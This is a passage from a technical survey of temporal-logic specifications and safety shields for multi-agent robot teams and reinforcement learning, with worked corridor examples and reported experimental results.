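| A holds a can, B pushes a box | false | true | true |
| Both robots do both | true | true | true |

The goal one(h ∧ p) is harder to meet than h ∧ p, because a single robot must do both jobs. Banning it is therefore more lenient than banning h ∧ p. If a robot tends to drop its can when it pushes something, the designer wants G ¬one(h ∧ p). The formula G ¬(h ∧ p) would also forbid B from pushing a box whenever A was holding a can, even at the other end of the warehouse.

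### Translating TeamingLTL into ordinary LTL

Standard tools do not read TeamingLTL, so Fawcett and Konidaris give a procedure that turns each formula into ordinary LTL. It works through the formula and replaces each new operator with a list of cases, one for each agent. For every agent i and group G it also adds a proposition m_{i,G}, meaning that agent i belongs to group G. "At least one member of G is at the chute" becomes

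(m_{A,G} ∧ atA) ∨ (m_{B,G} ∧ atB).

The procedure then adds rules stating that every agent belongs to the whole team, members of a subgroup also belong to the group that contains it, and separate groups share no members.

With N agents and d layers of nested team operators, the number of terms grows by a factor on the order of N^d. With eight agents, the factor is roughly 64 for two layers and 512 for three. The short formula is easier for the designer to write, but the computer still has to process the long one.

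In TeamingLTL, ψ and ¬ψ are not exact opposites, because ¬ applies to what the agents do but leaves the rules of group membership in place. Suppose a designer tries to keep two robots from sharing cell 3 by writing G ¬(2 in3), where in3 means "in cell 3". The formula 2 in3 requires two separate groups, each with a robot in cell 3. Under the published definitions, its negation is true if either group is empty, even if both robots are in the cell. It is safer to have the checking program search for a run that satisfies F(2 in3) under any grouping, and to accept the system only if none exists. Fawcett and Konidaris warn that whoever verifies a program must negate the complete translated formula, and that the program must report each agent's groups at every step.

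The first of three settings used to demonstrate the logic is a grocery shop where six cashiers each take a half-hour break in a four-hour shift. At least four must be working at all times, which is written G(4 w), where w means "working". Three cashiers wanted their break two hours into the shift, which would have left only three working, so the schedule failed the check. It passed after one of those breaks was moved to three and a half hours into the shift.

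In the second demonstration, a dispatcher sends teams to emergencies. A major traffic accident needs three police agents, a medical agent and a fire agent, who form an exclusive group until every agent reports that the accident is over. In the third, robots collect recycling. One formula made all the robots in a simulated grid collect cans, and another assigned two robots to cans and two to boxes. On physical robots, the same formula worked for a single robot and for several. The researchers could generate controllers for up to eight agents before the computation took too long. These demonstrations show that the logic can be used, but not whether designers make fewer mistakes with it.

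### Counting agents and listing their capabilities

According to *Temporal Logic Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2021), some earlier specifications for swarms could require all robots or some robots to visit a region, but could not restrict how many were there. In *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis*, Xu and Julius (2016) extended signal temporal logic (STL) to count agents. An inner formula describes a task for one agent, and an outer formula describes how many agents in each subgroup complete it. Xu and Julius used the logic to infer such formulas from recorded movements.

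*Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) applies the two-layer design to LTL. Its counting proposition [φ, m] is true if at least m robots satisfy φ. In the corridor, [F at, 2] means that at least two robots each reach the chute, possibly at different times, while F [at, 2] means that at some time at least two are there together.

Counting logic can also set an upper limit, because ¬[φ, m] means that fewer than m robots satisfy φ. The ban on sharing a cell becomes

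G ¬[in1, 2] ∧ G ¬[in2, 2] ∧ … ∧ G ¬[in6, 2].

A ban on swaps between cells 3 and 4 is

G ¬([in3 ∧ X in4, 1] ∧ [in4 ∧ X in3, 1]).

No robot can satisfy both inner formulas in the same step, so the clause applies only when two robots swap places. The corridor needs six clauses against sharing a cell and five against swaps, regardless of the number of robots. When the clauses named individual robots, a team of four needed 96 of them.

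The savings are larger for tasks that need several robots. To say in ordinary LTL that at least five of twenty robots are in a region, the designer has to list all 15,504 possible sets of five. Sahin and colleagues also show that if all robots move alike and the inner formulas contain no temporal operators, a planner only has to track how many robots are in each place. The size of the planning problem then does not depend on the number of robots, and the researchers solved cases with hundreds of them.

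Requirements that several robots do something at once depend on timing. If two robots must be in position together for a single step and one runs a step late, the team fails. Sahin and colleagues therefore also plan paths that satisfy the formula for any delay between robots up to a chosen limit. Counting logic is still in use. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) gives the example F [p, N/2], which requires that at least half of the agents eventually satisfy p at the same time. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2025) treat the group as one swarm and write STL tasks for it rather than for individual agents, so the dimension of the planning problem does not grow with the number of agents.

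Robots in a team often differ in what they can do. Capability temporal logic (CaTL), which Jones and colleagues introduced in 2019, covers such teams. As Leahy, Jones and Vasile (2020) define it in *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams*, its basic unit is a task with a duration, a type of region and a minimum number of agents for each capability. For example,

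(10, field, {camera: 2, gripper: 1})

requires every location labelled "field" to have at least two agents with a camera and one with a gripper for ten time steps. A robot that has both counts towards both numbers. The robustness value of a task is the smallest surplus of agents over the required number. If it is 1, the team can lose any one robot and still meet the requirement.

CaTL has no negation and can only set minimum numbers of robots, so adding a robot can never make a satisfied formula false. It therefore cannot forbid two robots from sharing a cell. CaTL suits requirements that enough robots be present, but the designer has to specify limits on crowding outside the logic.

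CaTL also cannot require the same agent to perform two actions, as Fang and Kress-Gazit (2024) point out in *High-Level, Collaborative Task Planning Grammar and Execution for Heterogeneous Agents*. Their own logic attaches a label, called a binding, to each part of a task. Parts with the same binding go to the same agent or agents, and the planner chooses which. For instance,

F[(regionB ∧ moisture)^2 ∧ (regionA ∧ pickup)^1]

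requires the agents with binding 2 to measure moisture in region B while those with binding 1 pick up a soil sample in region A. An agent can have several bindings, and several agents can share one. In a simulated farm with four robots, the planner used all four for a longer version of this task, but two would have been enough.

The position of the negation determines who is responsible. With bindings, (¬pickup)^1 means that none of the agents with binding 1 picks up a sample, while ¬(pickup^1) means that at least one of them does not. A safety rule usually needs the first form. In TeamingLTL, an unassigned "pickup" means that some agent picks up a sample, so ¬pickup means that no agent does. Fang and Kress-Gazit's logic cannot state deadlines or require fewer than a given number of agents.

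### What a coalition can guarantee

All these logics describe what happens in a run. "Every agent can prevent a breach" is a claim about what each agent is able to bring about. Such claims are usually written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002).

ATL describes a system as a concurrent game structure, which is like a Markov game with a labelling function but without rewards or probabilities. The agents are called players, and their combined moves fully determine the next state. If a robot's wheels may slip, the designer can model the slip as an extra player's move.

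A strategy gives a player's next move for every possible history of states. For a coalition C, which is a subset of the players, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true in a state when the members of C have strategies that make φ hold in every run that can follow, whatever the other players do. Alur and colleagues explain this as a game in which one side chooses moves for C at each step, an opponent then chooses moves for everyone else, and C's side must be able to win whatever the opponent chooses.

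Let "crash" be true when the corridor robots share a cell or have just swapped places. (The joint state must store their previous cells for this.) From the usual starting positions, with A in cell 1 and B in cell 6, ATL gives these results:

| Formula | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G ¬crash | No combination of moves ever leads to a crash. | false |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash | A can rule out a crash whatever B does. | false: B can drive left until it hits A |
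| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬crash | B can rule out a crash whatever A does. | false: A can drive right until it hits B |
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ G ¬crash | A and B can rule out a crash together. | true: both can wait forever |

Neither robot can prevent a crash alone, so a specification that makes only one of them responsible for safety cannot be met. Alur and colleagues, by contrast, describe a railway crossing where a train must request permission to enter, and a controller may grant, refuse or delay it. Before granting permission, the controller can keep the train out forever by itself, so safety need not depend on the train.

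Some coalitions can also guarantee a goal that others cannot. Suppose a robot "delivers safely" if it reaches the chute with no crash before or on arrival. A can guarantee this for itself from the start, because it reaches cell 3 in two steps, when B can be no nearer than cell 4. B cannot guarantee it alone, because A can park at the chute. If they cooperate, both robots can deliver safely. Alur and colleagues draw the same distinction for processors that share a memory. Requiring that the processors can always cooperate to give a particular processor access is weaker than requiring that this processor can get access whatever the others do.

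With ATL, Aruta and colleagues can write both meanings of "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". For three rovers, they are:

- each by itself: ⟨⟨R1⟩⟩ G ¬hazard1 ∧ ⟨⟨R2⟩⟩ G ¬hazard2 ∧ ⟨⟨R3⟩⟩ G ¬hazard3
- as a coalition: ⟨⟨R1, R2, R3⟩⟩ G ¬hazard

If each rover can keep itself out, the three together can keep everyone out, because each can follow its own strategy. The reverse does not hold, as the corridor shows. The coalition formula also depends on how the labelling function defines "hazard". If "hazard" is true only when all three rovers are in the area, the formula allows two of them to enter.

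To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G φ, a program starts with all states in which φ is true. It removes each state from which C has no moves that are sure to keep the system in the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash in the corridor, it removes the states with A in cell 1 and B in cell 2, because A crashes if B moves left. It then removes the states with A in cell 2 and B in cell 3, because A can only retreat to cell 1, and B can follow it to cell 2. In the end, no state with A to the left of B remains. The running time is proportional to the length of the formula and the number of transitions, but the number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of robots.

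Agents that can guarantee each of two goals separately may not be able to guarantee both together. In some corridors, the robots can avoid a crash forever by waiting, and they can both deliver if crashes don't matter, but no single plan lets them both deliver without ever crashing. ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ G ¬crash and ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F(doneA ∧ doneB) are then both true. ATL*, an extension of ATL, allows the formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩(G ¬crash ∧ F(doneA ∧ doneB)), which requires one plan that achieves both goals. Checking ATL* formulas can take doubly exponential time.

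### "Able never to crash" and "will never crash"

The formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ G ¬crash means that robots A and B, acting together, can avoid ever crashing. Since the coalition includes both robots and no other agent can oppose them, the formula requires only that at least one crash-free run exist. It is true of the corridor before training, and training cannot make it false, because it depends on which moves are available rather than which ones the robots choose.

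"The team will never crash" is a claim about the trained policies, which must satisfy G ¬crash under the strict definition. Suppose two robots approach the chute from opposite sides and each enters it with probability one half. Their policies fail this requirement, even though both robots could have waited.

Robots can also collide when neither acts randomly. Suppose an engineer trains two teams, one in which A always goes first and another in which B always goes first. Neither team ever crashes. But if A from the first team is paired with B from the second, both robots enter cell 3 at once, because each is following its part of a different safe plan. An ATL formula can state that suitable strategies exist for the coalition, but not how its members come to choose matching ones. ATL also lets strategies depend on the full history of joint states, which a robot with only local sensors may not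 know. With such partial information, checking ATL formulas is undecidable in general.

Many reinforcement learning methods produce policies that give every available move a nonzero probability. If both robots in the corridor use such policies, a crash always remains possible, however rare, so they fail the strict requirement even though the team is able to meet it. An engineer can avoid this by having each robot always take its most probable move after training, but must then check that the robots' combined moves meet the requirement.

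Conversely, if the trained robots never crash, their behaviour proves that they can avoid crashing. An ATL check before training can therefore reveal a requirement that no policy could meet. For example, the robots cannot swap ends of the corridor without crashing, so ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩(¬crash U (a6 ∧ b1 ∧ ¬crash)) is false in the starting state.

After training, the engineer can use the same logic to check the team's actual behaviour by removing from the game every move that the policies never make. If ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G ¬crash holds in the reduced game, no combination of the remaining moves leads to a crash, so the trained team will never crash in that model.

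## How are learning agents held to a written specification?

If robots can wreck each other while they learn, checking the team against its formula after training is too late. A shield applies the formula from the first training step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields, previously attached to ordinary control systems, for a single learning agent. An engineer computes the shield before training from the safety formula and a rough model of the environment. The shield then checks every action, whatever learning algorithm produced it.

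### Computing a shield

The corridor robots so far could stop at once, so a shield for them would only have to look one step ahead. If they were heavier, a moving robot would cover one more cell whether it drove on or braked, and a stopped robot would need a step to start moving again. A collision between two such robots could become unavoidable before they touch.

The computation first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one by one. For G ¬crash, where "crash" again covers shared cells and swaps, two states are enough. The automaton starts in "fine so far" and moves permanently to "violated" when it reads a label containing crash. The clause against swapping cells 3 and 4 needs a third state, which records that A was in cell 3 and B in cell 4 one step ago. Every safety formula in LTL has an automaton of this kind, and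 the formula's bad prefixes are the label sequences that lead to "violated".

The engineer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that lists what can happen after each joint action. It can omit probabilities and details that don't affect safety, such as the parcels. It must include every outcome that can occur, but it may also include some that cannot.

A program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player safety game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. One player represents the environment and can do anything the abstraction lists, such as making a wheel slip. The other player chooses the agents' actions and wins if the automaton never reaches "violated".

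To solve the game, the program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the second player can win whatever the environment does. It removes losing states round by round, as in the ATL check of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash. For two heavy robots driving towards each other, the result depends on how many cells apart they are (cells 1 and 6 are 5 apart):

| Cells apart | Joint actions that keep the robots safe |
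|---|---|
| 5 | all four combinations of driving on and braking |
| 4 | all except both driving on |
| 3 | only both braking |
| 2 or 1 | none |

At a distance of 2, both robots roll into the same cell whatever they do, so the program removes that state in the first round even though the robots have not crashed yet. At a distance of 3, both must brake, because a robot still moving at a distance of 1 will hit the other. At a distance of 4, either robot may keep moving, but not both.

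The finished shield allows an action only if it is sure to keep the game in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. Before the agent chooses, the shield can give it a list of safe actions. After the agent has chosen, the shield can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, which also works for an agent that has finished training. If the shield replaces actions during training, the engineer has to decide whether to penalize the unsafe action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. The learned policy may still include unsafe actions under either rule, so the shield has to stay on after training.

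The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres a second flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6. The learner can therefore concentrate on saving energy, without having to overflow the tank to learn this limit.

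Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never violates the specification in any environment that behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. The proof doesn't cover what happens after the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because their game counts as won at that point.

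### Shields for teams

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presented the first method with such a guarantee for several learners. Its central shield treats the team as one agent whose actions are joint actions. When a joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible. If the heavy robots are 4 cells apart and both choose to drive on, the shield brakes one of them, although neither action is dangerous by itself.

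The worked example is a corridor of six cells with two agents. The abstraction keeps only the distance between them. The formula bans a distance of zero and a list of dangerous joint actions for agents in neighbouring cells, including driving at each other. Because the formula can include actions, it prevents the agents from swapping cells without recording either agent's previous cell.

Such a coarse abstraction can make the shield block moves that are safe. Suppose a robot that drives into the end wall stays where it is. If two robots in adjacent cells both move right, they don't collide in the middle of the corridor, but if the front robot is already at the wall in cell 6, the one behind hits it. A shield that tracks only the distance between the robots cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to block the move everywhere to prevent the collision.

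The number of joint states and joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so a central shield soon becomes too large to compute. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their maps.

They therefore also built factored shields, each of which monitors one region and the agents currently in it. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. A robot can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield allows it to leave and the first allows it to enter. Otherwise, it stays put. The second shield must also keep other robots out of cell 4 until the first robot has left, in case the first shield blocks the move. The researchers drew the regions by hand.

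They tested both kinds on four grid maps where two agents had to reach their targets. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent ignores the other except where conflicts have occurred. The figures are averages from evaluation episodes after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
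| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Agents did not collide under either kind of shield. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, possibly because it removed actions that disrupt learning. Agents with factored shields earned less than those with the central shield on every map, and only about half as much on the MIT map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute such losses to delays when agents pass from one shield to another.

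Factored shields also worked for teams too large for a central one. They were tested on two navigation tasks, each with four agents trained using a deep-learning algorithm called MADDPG. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in the "cross" task and 14,419 in the "antipodal" task, while agents with factored shields had none in either. Reward was about the same in the cross task, but the unshielded agents received more reward in the antipodal task. The agents could only take positions on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, so these results do not cover what might happen between grid points.

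Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the waiting at borders. A shield with no information about the other side of its border must allow for the worst case there, so it turns back agents that could have crossed safely. Their shields follow the agents instead of covering fixed regions. Each shield starts with one agent and covers the states that agent can reach in the next few steps. Shields merge when their agents come close and split when the agents part. If the whole team gathers in one place, the shields merge into one central shield, with all the computation that requires.

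All these shields need the next actions of several agents as input. Other methods, such as the one in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), give each agent its own filter.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, the shield may block nearly every action. A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small risk of violation.

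*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields. For each action in each state, it calculates the risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. The library can also model the environment as a game in which the shield guards one coalition and all other players are treated as hostile. The requirement is then a formula in a probabilistic logic related to ATL.

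In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent soon learned to do so, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded one throughout training. The software's main limitation is that it stores every state explicitly, so it only handles small environments. A family of grid worlds can be translated into models automatically, but a translator for a standard multi-agent library is still future work, so anyone who wants to shield a learning team has to write the model by hand.

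Small risks add up, so limiting the risk of each action does not guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run. If a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1 per cent, an agent can take that risk at every step. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier probabilistic shields, which limit the risk of each action separately.

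They also prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. Suppose chance sends a robot to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless button and one that is certain to cause an accident, and the overall risk may be at most one half. A robot that would press the dangerous button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would press it in both is not. When the robot is about to press the dangerous button in the first room, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the button in either room, it interferes with a policy that presses only that button and is therefore within the limit. If it blocks neither, it allows a policy that is certain to cause an accident. A classical shield avoids this dilemma because it bans all risk, and it can apply that ban to each action without information about what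 the agent would have done elsewhere.

Heck and colleagues settle for shields that always keep the total risk within the limit and could not allow any further policy without exceeding it. They build these from records of the agent's choices, adding a choice only if the total risk stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a risk limit of 20 per cent, a reckless agent crashed with 24 per cent probability. An older type of probabilistic shield allowed all its choices, while the classical shield prevented every crash but allowed only 21 per cent of the choices. One of the new shields allowed 66 per cent and kept the risk at 20 per cent. The method requires every transition probability to be known, and the tests involved single agents.

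### Can a penalty replace the formula?

A much simpler alternative to the formula, the abstraction and the game is to subtract a large penalty from the reward at each collision. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this on their four maps by raising the penalty step by step.

With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone, no penalty guaranteed an evaluation free of collisions. Higher penalties also made the agents take longer routes, and on the MIT and SUNY maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly at a fairly low penalty, but it could not guarantee zero either. However, at the standard penalty of 30, independent Q-learning had no collisions on the MIT map and received more reward there than either shielded team.

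In the corridor, a crash penalty can be either too small or too large for the same two robots. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 100 and a crash carries a penalty of C. Early in training, A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, choosing among its three moves at random. If A enters the chute cell, it has a one-in-three chance of crashing, so its expected reward is 100 − C/3. With C = 150, the expected reward is 50, and A learns to enter despite the crashes. With C = 600, it is −100, and A learns to avoid the chute before B has had time to become predictable.

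A learner that always found the best policy would stop crashing in a deterministic simulator once the penalty was large enough, but actual learners can still crash because they explore, make errors and adapt to teammates who are still changing. If the environment is itself random, a fixed penalty also leaves some risks worth taking. With C = 1,000, a shortcut that saves time worth 1 raises the expected reward whenever it causes a crash less than once in a thousand tries. Even a well-chosen penalty cannot make training safe, because the agents learn about the penalty by colliding.

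### Limits on expected cost

Constrained Markov games keep safety separate from the reward. Besides the reward, the game has a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit d. The team must solve

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected total cost per episode.

The limit applies to an average. With d = 0.01 and a cost of 1 per collision, the team is allowed ten collisions in 1,000 episodes, whether they are spread over ten episodes or all happen in one. A team can therefore meet the limit and still violate G ¬collide under the strict definition. The unshielded agents in the "cross" task, with 207 collisions in 20,000 episodes, were just over this limit.

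Setting d = 0 removes the difference. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if collisions have zero probability. But training agents to meet this limit is very hard.

Some definitions discount the cost as well as the reward, which weakens the constraint further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066. A team could then have one such collision in every episode and still meet a limit of 0.01.

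The usual way to train under a limit is to put a price λ on cost and let the algorithm adjust it. The team maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

and after each round of training the algorithm changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. If the team overspends, the price rises, and if it stays below the limit, the price falls. The method is still a penalty, but the engineer chooses an acceptable amount of cost instead of guessing the right price.

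Most studies use two methods by Gu and colleagues as baselines. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds this penalty to MAPPO, the standard multi-agent algorithm. MACPO updates the agents one at a time, accounting for the changes already made to earlier agents. For each agent, it looks for the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If no small change keeps the cost within the limit, it makes one that reduces the cost. In theory every update keeps the team within the limit, but the practical version relies on samples and approximations, which can be wrong.

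In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) aim to reduce collisions and other unwanted events while a team learns. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains a neural network to simulate the environment, including these events, and the agents practise mostly in that simulation. The main test uses battles from the video game StarCraft, with a limit on lost units. After 100,000 steps in the real game, CA-MAMBA lost fewer units than both standard methods in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and limit, and had a higher win rate in 22. One of those methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian, typically needed ten to twenty times as many steps to catch up.

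No method met the limit of zero losses within 100,000 steps, and only MAPPO-Lagrangian met it within 5 million, in one battle. CA-MAMBA met five of the twelve limits above zero.

Shmueli and Shperberg also compared different weights on the cost in a battle of eight units against eight. The cost in the table is the number of units the team lost, plus its survivors if any enemies remain at the end, so the worst possible result is 8. At a weight of 1, cost and reward count equally.

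| Price | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| adjusted during training (0.54 at the end) | 2.05 | 95% |
| fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

At the highest penalty, the agents avoided combat and never won, much like the agents that gave up on their targets in the 2021 test. The learned penalty avoided that extreme, but the team still lost about two units per battle even though the limit was zero.

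The simulation also made the agents look safer than they were. It underestimated the team's cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the cases the researchers describe. They therefore set the penalty weight from measured costs. If the weight then settles, the team's average cost meets the limit, but the proof does not bound how many episodes exceed it. The weight is also not guaranteed to settle.

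Like a shared reward, a team cost does not show which agent caused it. In a test in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), three agents push a shared load past obstacles. If the load hits an obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, they all learn to push less, when perhaps one should have pushed sideways. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each agent's action affected the robustness of the team's STL formula and assigns each agent a cost in proportion. Suppose a violation adds 0.3 to the team cost and the agents' influences are 2, 1 and 1. Their individual costs are then 0.45, 0.225 and 0.225, which average 0.3. The calculation ignores the direction of the influence, so an agent that pushed the load away from the obstacle may receive as high a cost as one that pushed it closer.

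With one obstacle, the results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | No contact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Dividing the cost helped a lot, but the load still touched the obstacle in almost one episode in five. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided contact in only 17 per cent of episodes, compared with 21 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Constrained learning handles continuous movement and needs no abstraction or game. But a team that must satisfy G ¬collide on every run still needs another mechanism to prevent the remaining collisions.

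### Rewards from an automaton

Shields and cost limits tell agents what to avoid. The automaton of a formula can also supply the reward for a task. León and Belardinelli (2020), in *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a world like that of the game Minecraft, where agents make shears. They must fetch wood and iron, in either order, and then use a workbench:

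F(wood ∧ F bench) ∧ F(iron ∧ F bench).

Using the workbench should earn a reward only if the team has already fetched both materials. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but here it also depends on the past. Adding the automaton's state to the joint state solves this problem. The automaton's five states record what remains to be done: everything, the iron and then the bench, the wood and then the bench, only the bench, or nothing. The team receives its reward on entering the last state. Because each agent can observe the automaton's state, it can learn to act differently at different stages.

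León and Belardinelli restrict themselves to co-safe formulas, the mirror image of safety formulas: if one is true of a run, some finite opening stretch already settles that. "Never collide" is not co-safe on infinite runs, since a collision may always come later. If episodes end, a proposition "last" can mark the final step, and G ¬collide becomes

¬collide U (last ∧ ¬collide).

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) covers all of LTL, not just co-safe formulas. Its algorithm, ALMANAC, can handle several agents and several formulas at once, and the paper proves that it converges.

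Agents learn little from a reward given only when the whole task is complete, because random exploration rarely gets that far. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also uses the automaton to define subgoals and safety constraints, though for a single agent. It treats transitions into states from which the task can no longer succeed as safety constraints, and the other transitions as subgoals. When the agent misses a subgoal, the algorithm also learns from the attempt as if the place the agent reached had been the goal.

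One approach constrains the lowest safety value over the whole run instead of the sum of costs. The agent then only has to learn whether an action leads to a violation at some point, which is easier than predicting how much cost will accumulate. This constraint is closer to G ¬collide, which requires that a collision never happen, but the agent still relies on a neural network's estimate of whether a violation will occur.

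### What training alone cannot guarantee

Convergence describes what happens if training continues forever. An engineer would prefer a guarantee that the policy is almost certainly close to the best possible after a known number of training steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for an unknown environment this guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps in a run always settles whether the formula is true. "No collision in the first 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but G ¬collide over an endless run and "both robots eventually deliver" do not. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise prove that no learning algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for safety specifications in general.

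For example, suppose two robots must choose one of two lanes and drive in it forever without colliding. One lane has no collision risk, and the other has a risk of ε > 0 at each step. Robots that stay in the second lane eventually collide, however small ε is, so their probability of satisfying G ¬collide is 0, compared with 1 in the safe lane.

Suppose the engineer allows a million training steps and ε is one in a billion. Whichever lanes the robots try, the chance that they see no collision is at least 99.9 per cent. If they see none, they have no evidence about which lane is safe, and any rule for choosing a lane picks the wrong one at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements. Longer training does not solve this, because for any number of steps fixed in advance, some ε is too small to be likely to show up.

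A deadline removes this problem, because a risk too small to notice in training is then also too small to do much harm in use. Over 1,000 steps, for example, the bad lane causes a collision with a probability of at most one in a million.

The theorem also does not apply when the engineer has certain advance knowledge. If the engineer knows that any collision risk is either zero or at least one in 10,000 per step, about 30,000 collision-free steps in a lane are enough to declare it safe with 95 per cent confidence. A classical shield instead uses knowledge of which outcomes are possible. If the abstraction lists a collision as a possible outcome in the second lane, the shield closes that lane before training starts, without needing any samples and whatever the value of ε.

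The shield's guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The abstraction must include every outcome that can occur, and the labelling function must mark every crash. The system must also start in the winning region. At every step, the shield must have enough information about the joint state to determine the current state of the game, and the agents must carry out the actions it allows. If these conditions hold, the team never violates the formula, even if it learns nothing useful.

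Engineers often lack a reliable abstraction, so Xiao and colleagues train a neural network during early exploration to predict the environment, then compute their shields from its predictions. They claim safety only with high probability. If a rare slip never happens during that exploration, the network has no data showing that it can.

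## How is one team requirement divided among agents who act separately?

A central shield checks joint actions, so it needs every agent's choice before any of them moves. Agents that act separately each need a local action mask, which is the set of actions a shield allows that agent at a given moment. Every combination of actions that the masks allow must be safe.

Halving a barrier condition gives each robot its own limit because the condition is a sum with one term per robot. Most bans on joint actions are harder to split. Adalat and colleagues give a small example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). The corridor matches this example when A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, if 1 means entering the chute cell and the team does best when A goes first.

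| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | safe | safe |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A central shield allows all three safe joint actions. Suppose instead that each agent's mask may contain only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Agent 1's mask must exclude action 1 because agent 2 might also play 1, and agent 2's mask must exclude it for the same reason. The only joint action left is (0, 0), so both robots wait beside the chute forever.

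An obligation on agent 2 to always play 0, written G(p₂ = 0), solves this because agent 1 can then safely have both actions in its mask. The masks {0, 1} and {0} allow only (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the team never plays (1, 1) and can still earn the highest reward.

However, the team has lost the safe joint action (0, 1), and some such loss is unavoidable. Independent masks allow every combination of the individual actions they permit, so the allowed joint actions form a rectangle in the table, and the three safe joint actions do not. Larger teams can lose much more. If at most one of ten robots may enter a cell, 11 joint actions are safe, but independent masks can allow only two of them, by letting one chosen robot enter or wait and making the other nine wait.

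### Masks grown from a central shield

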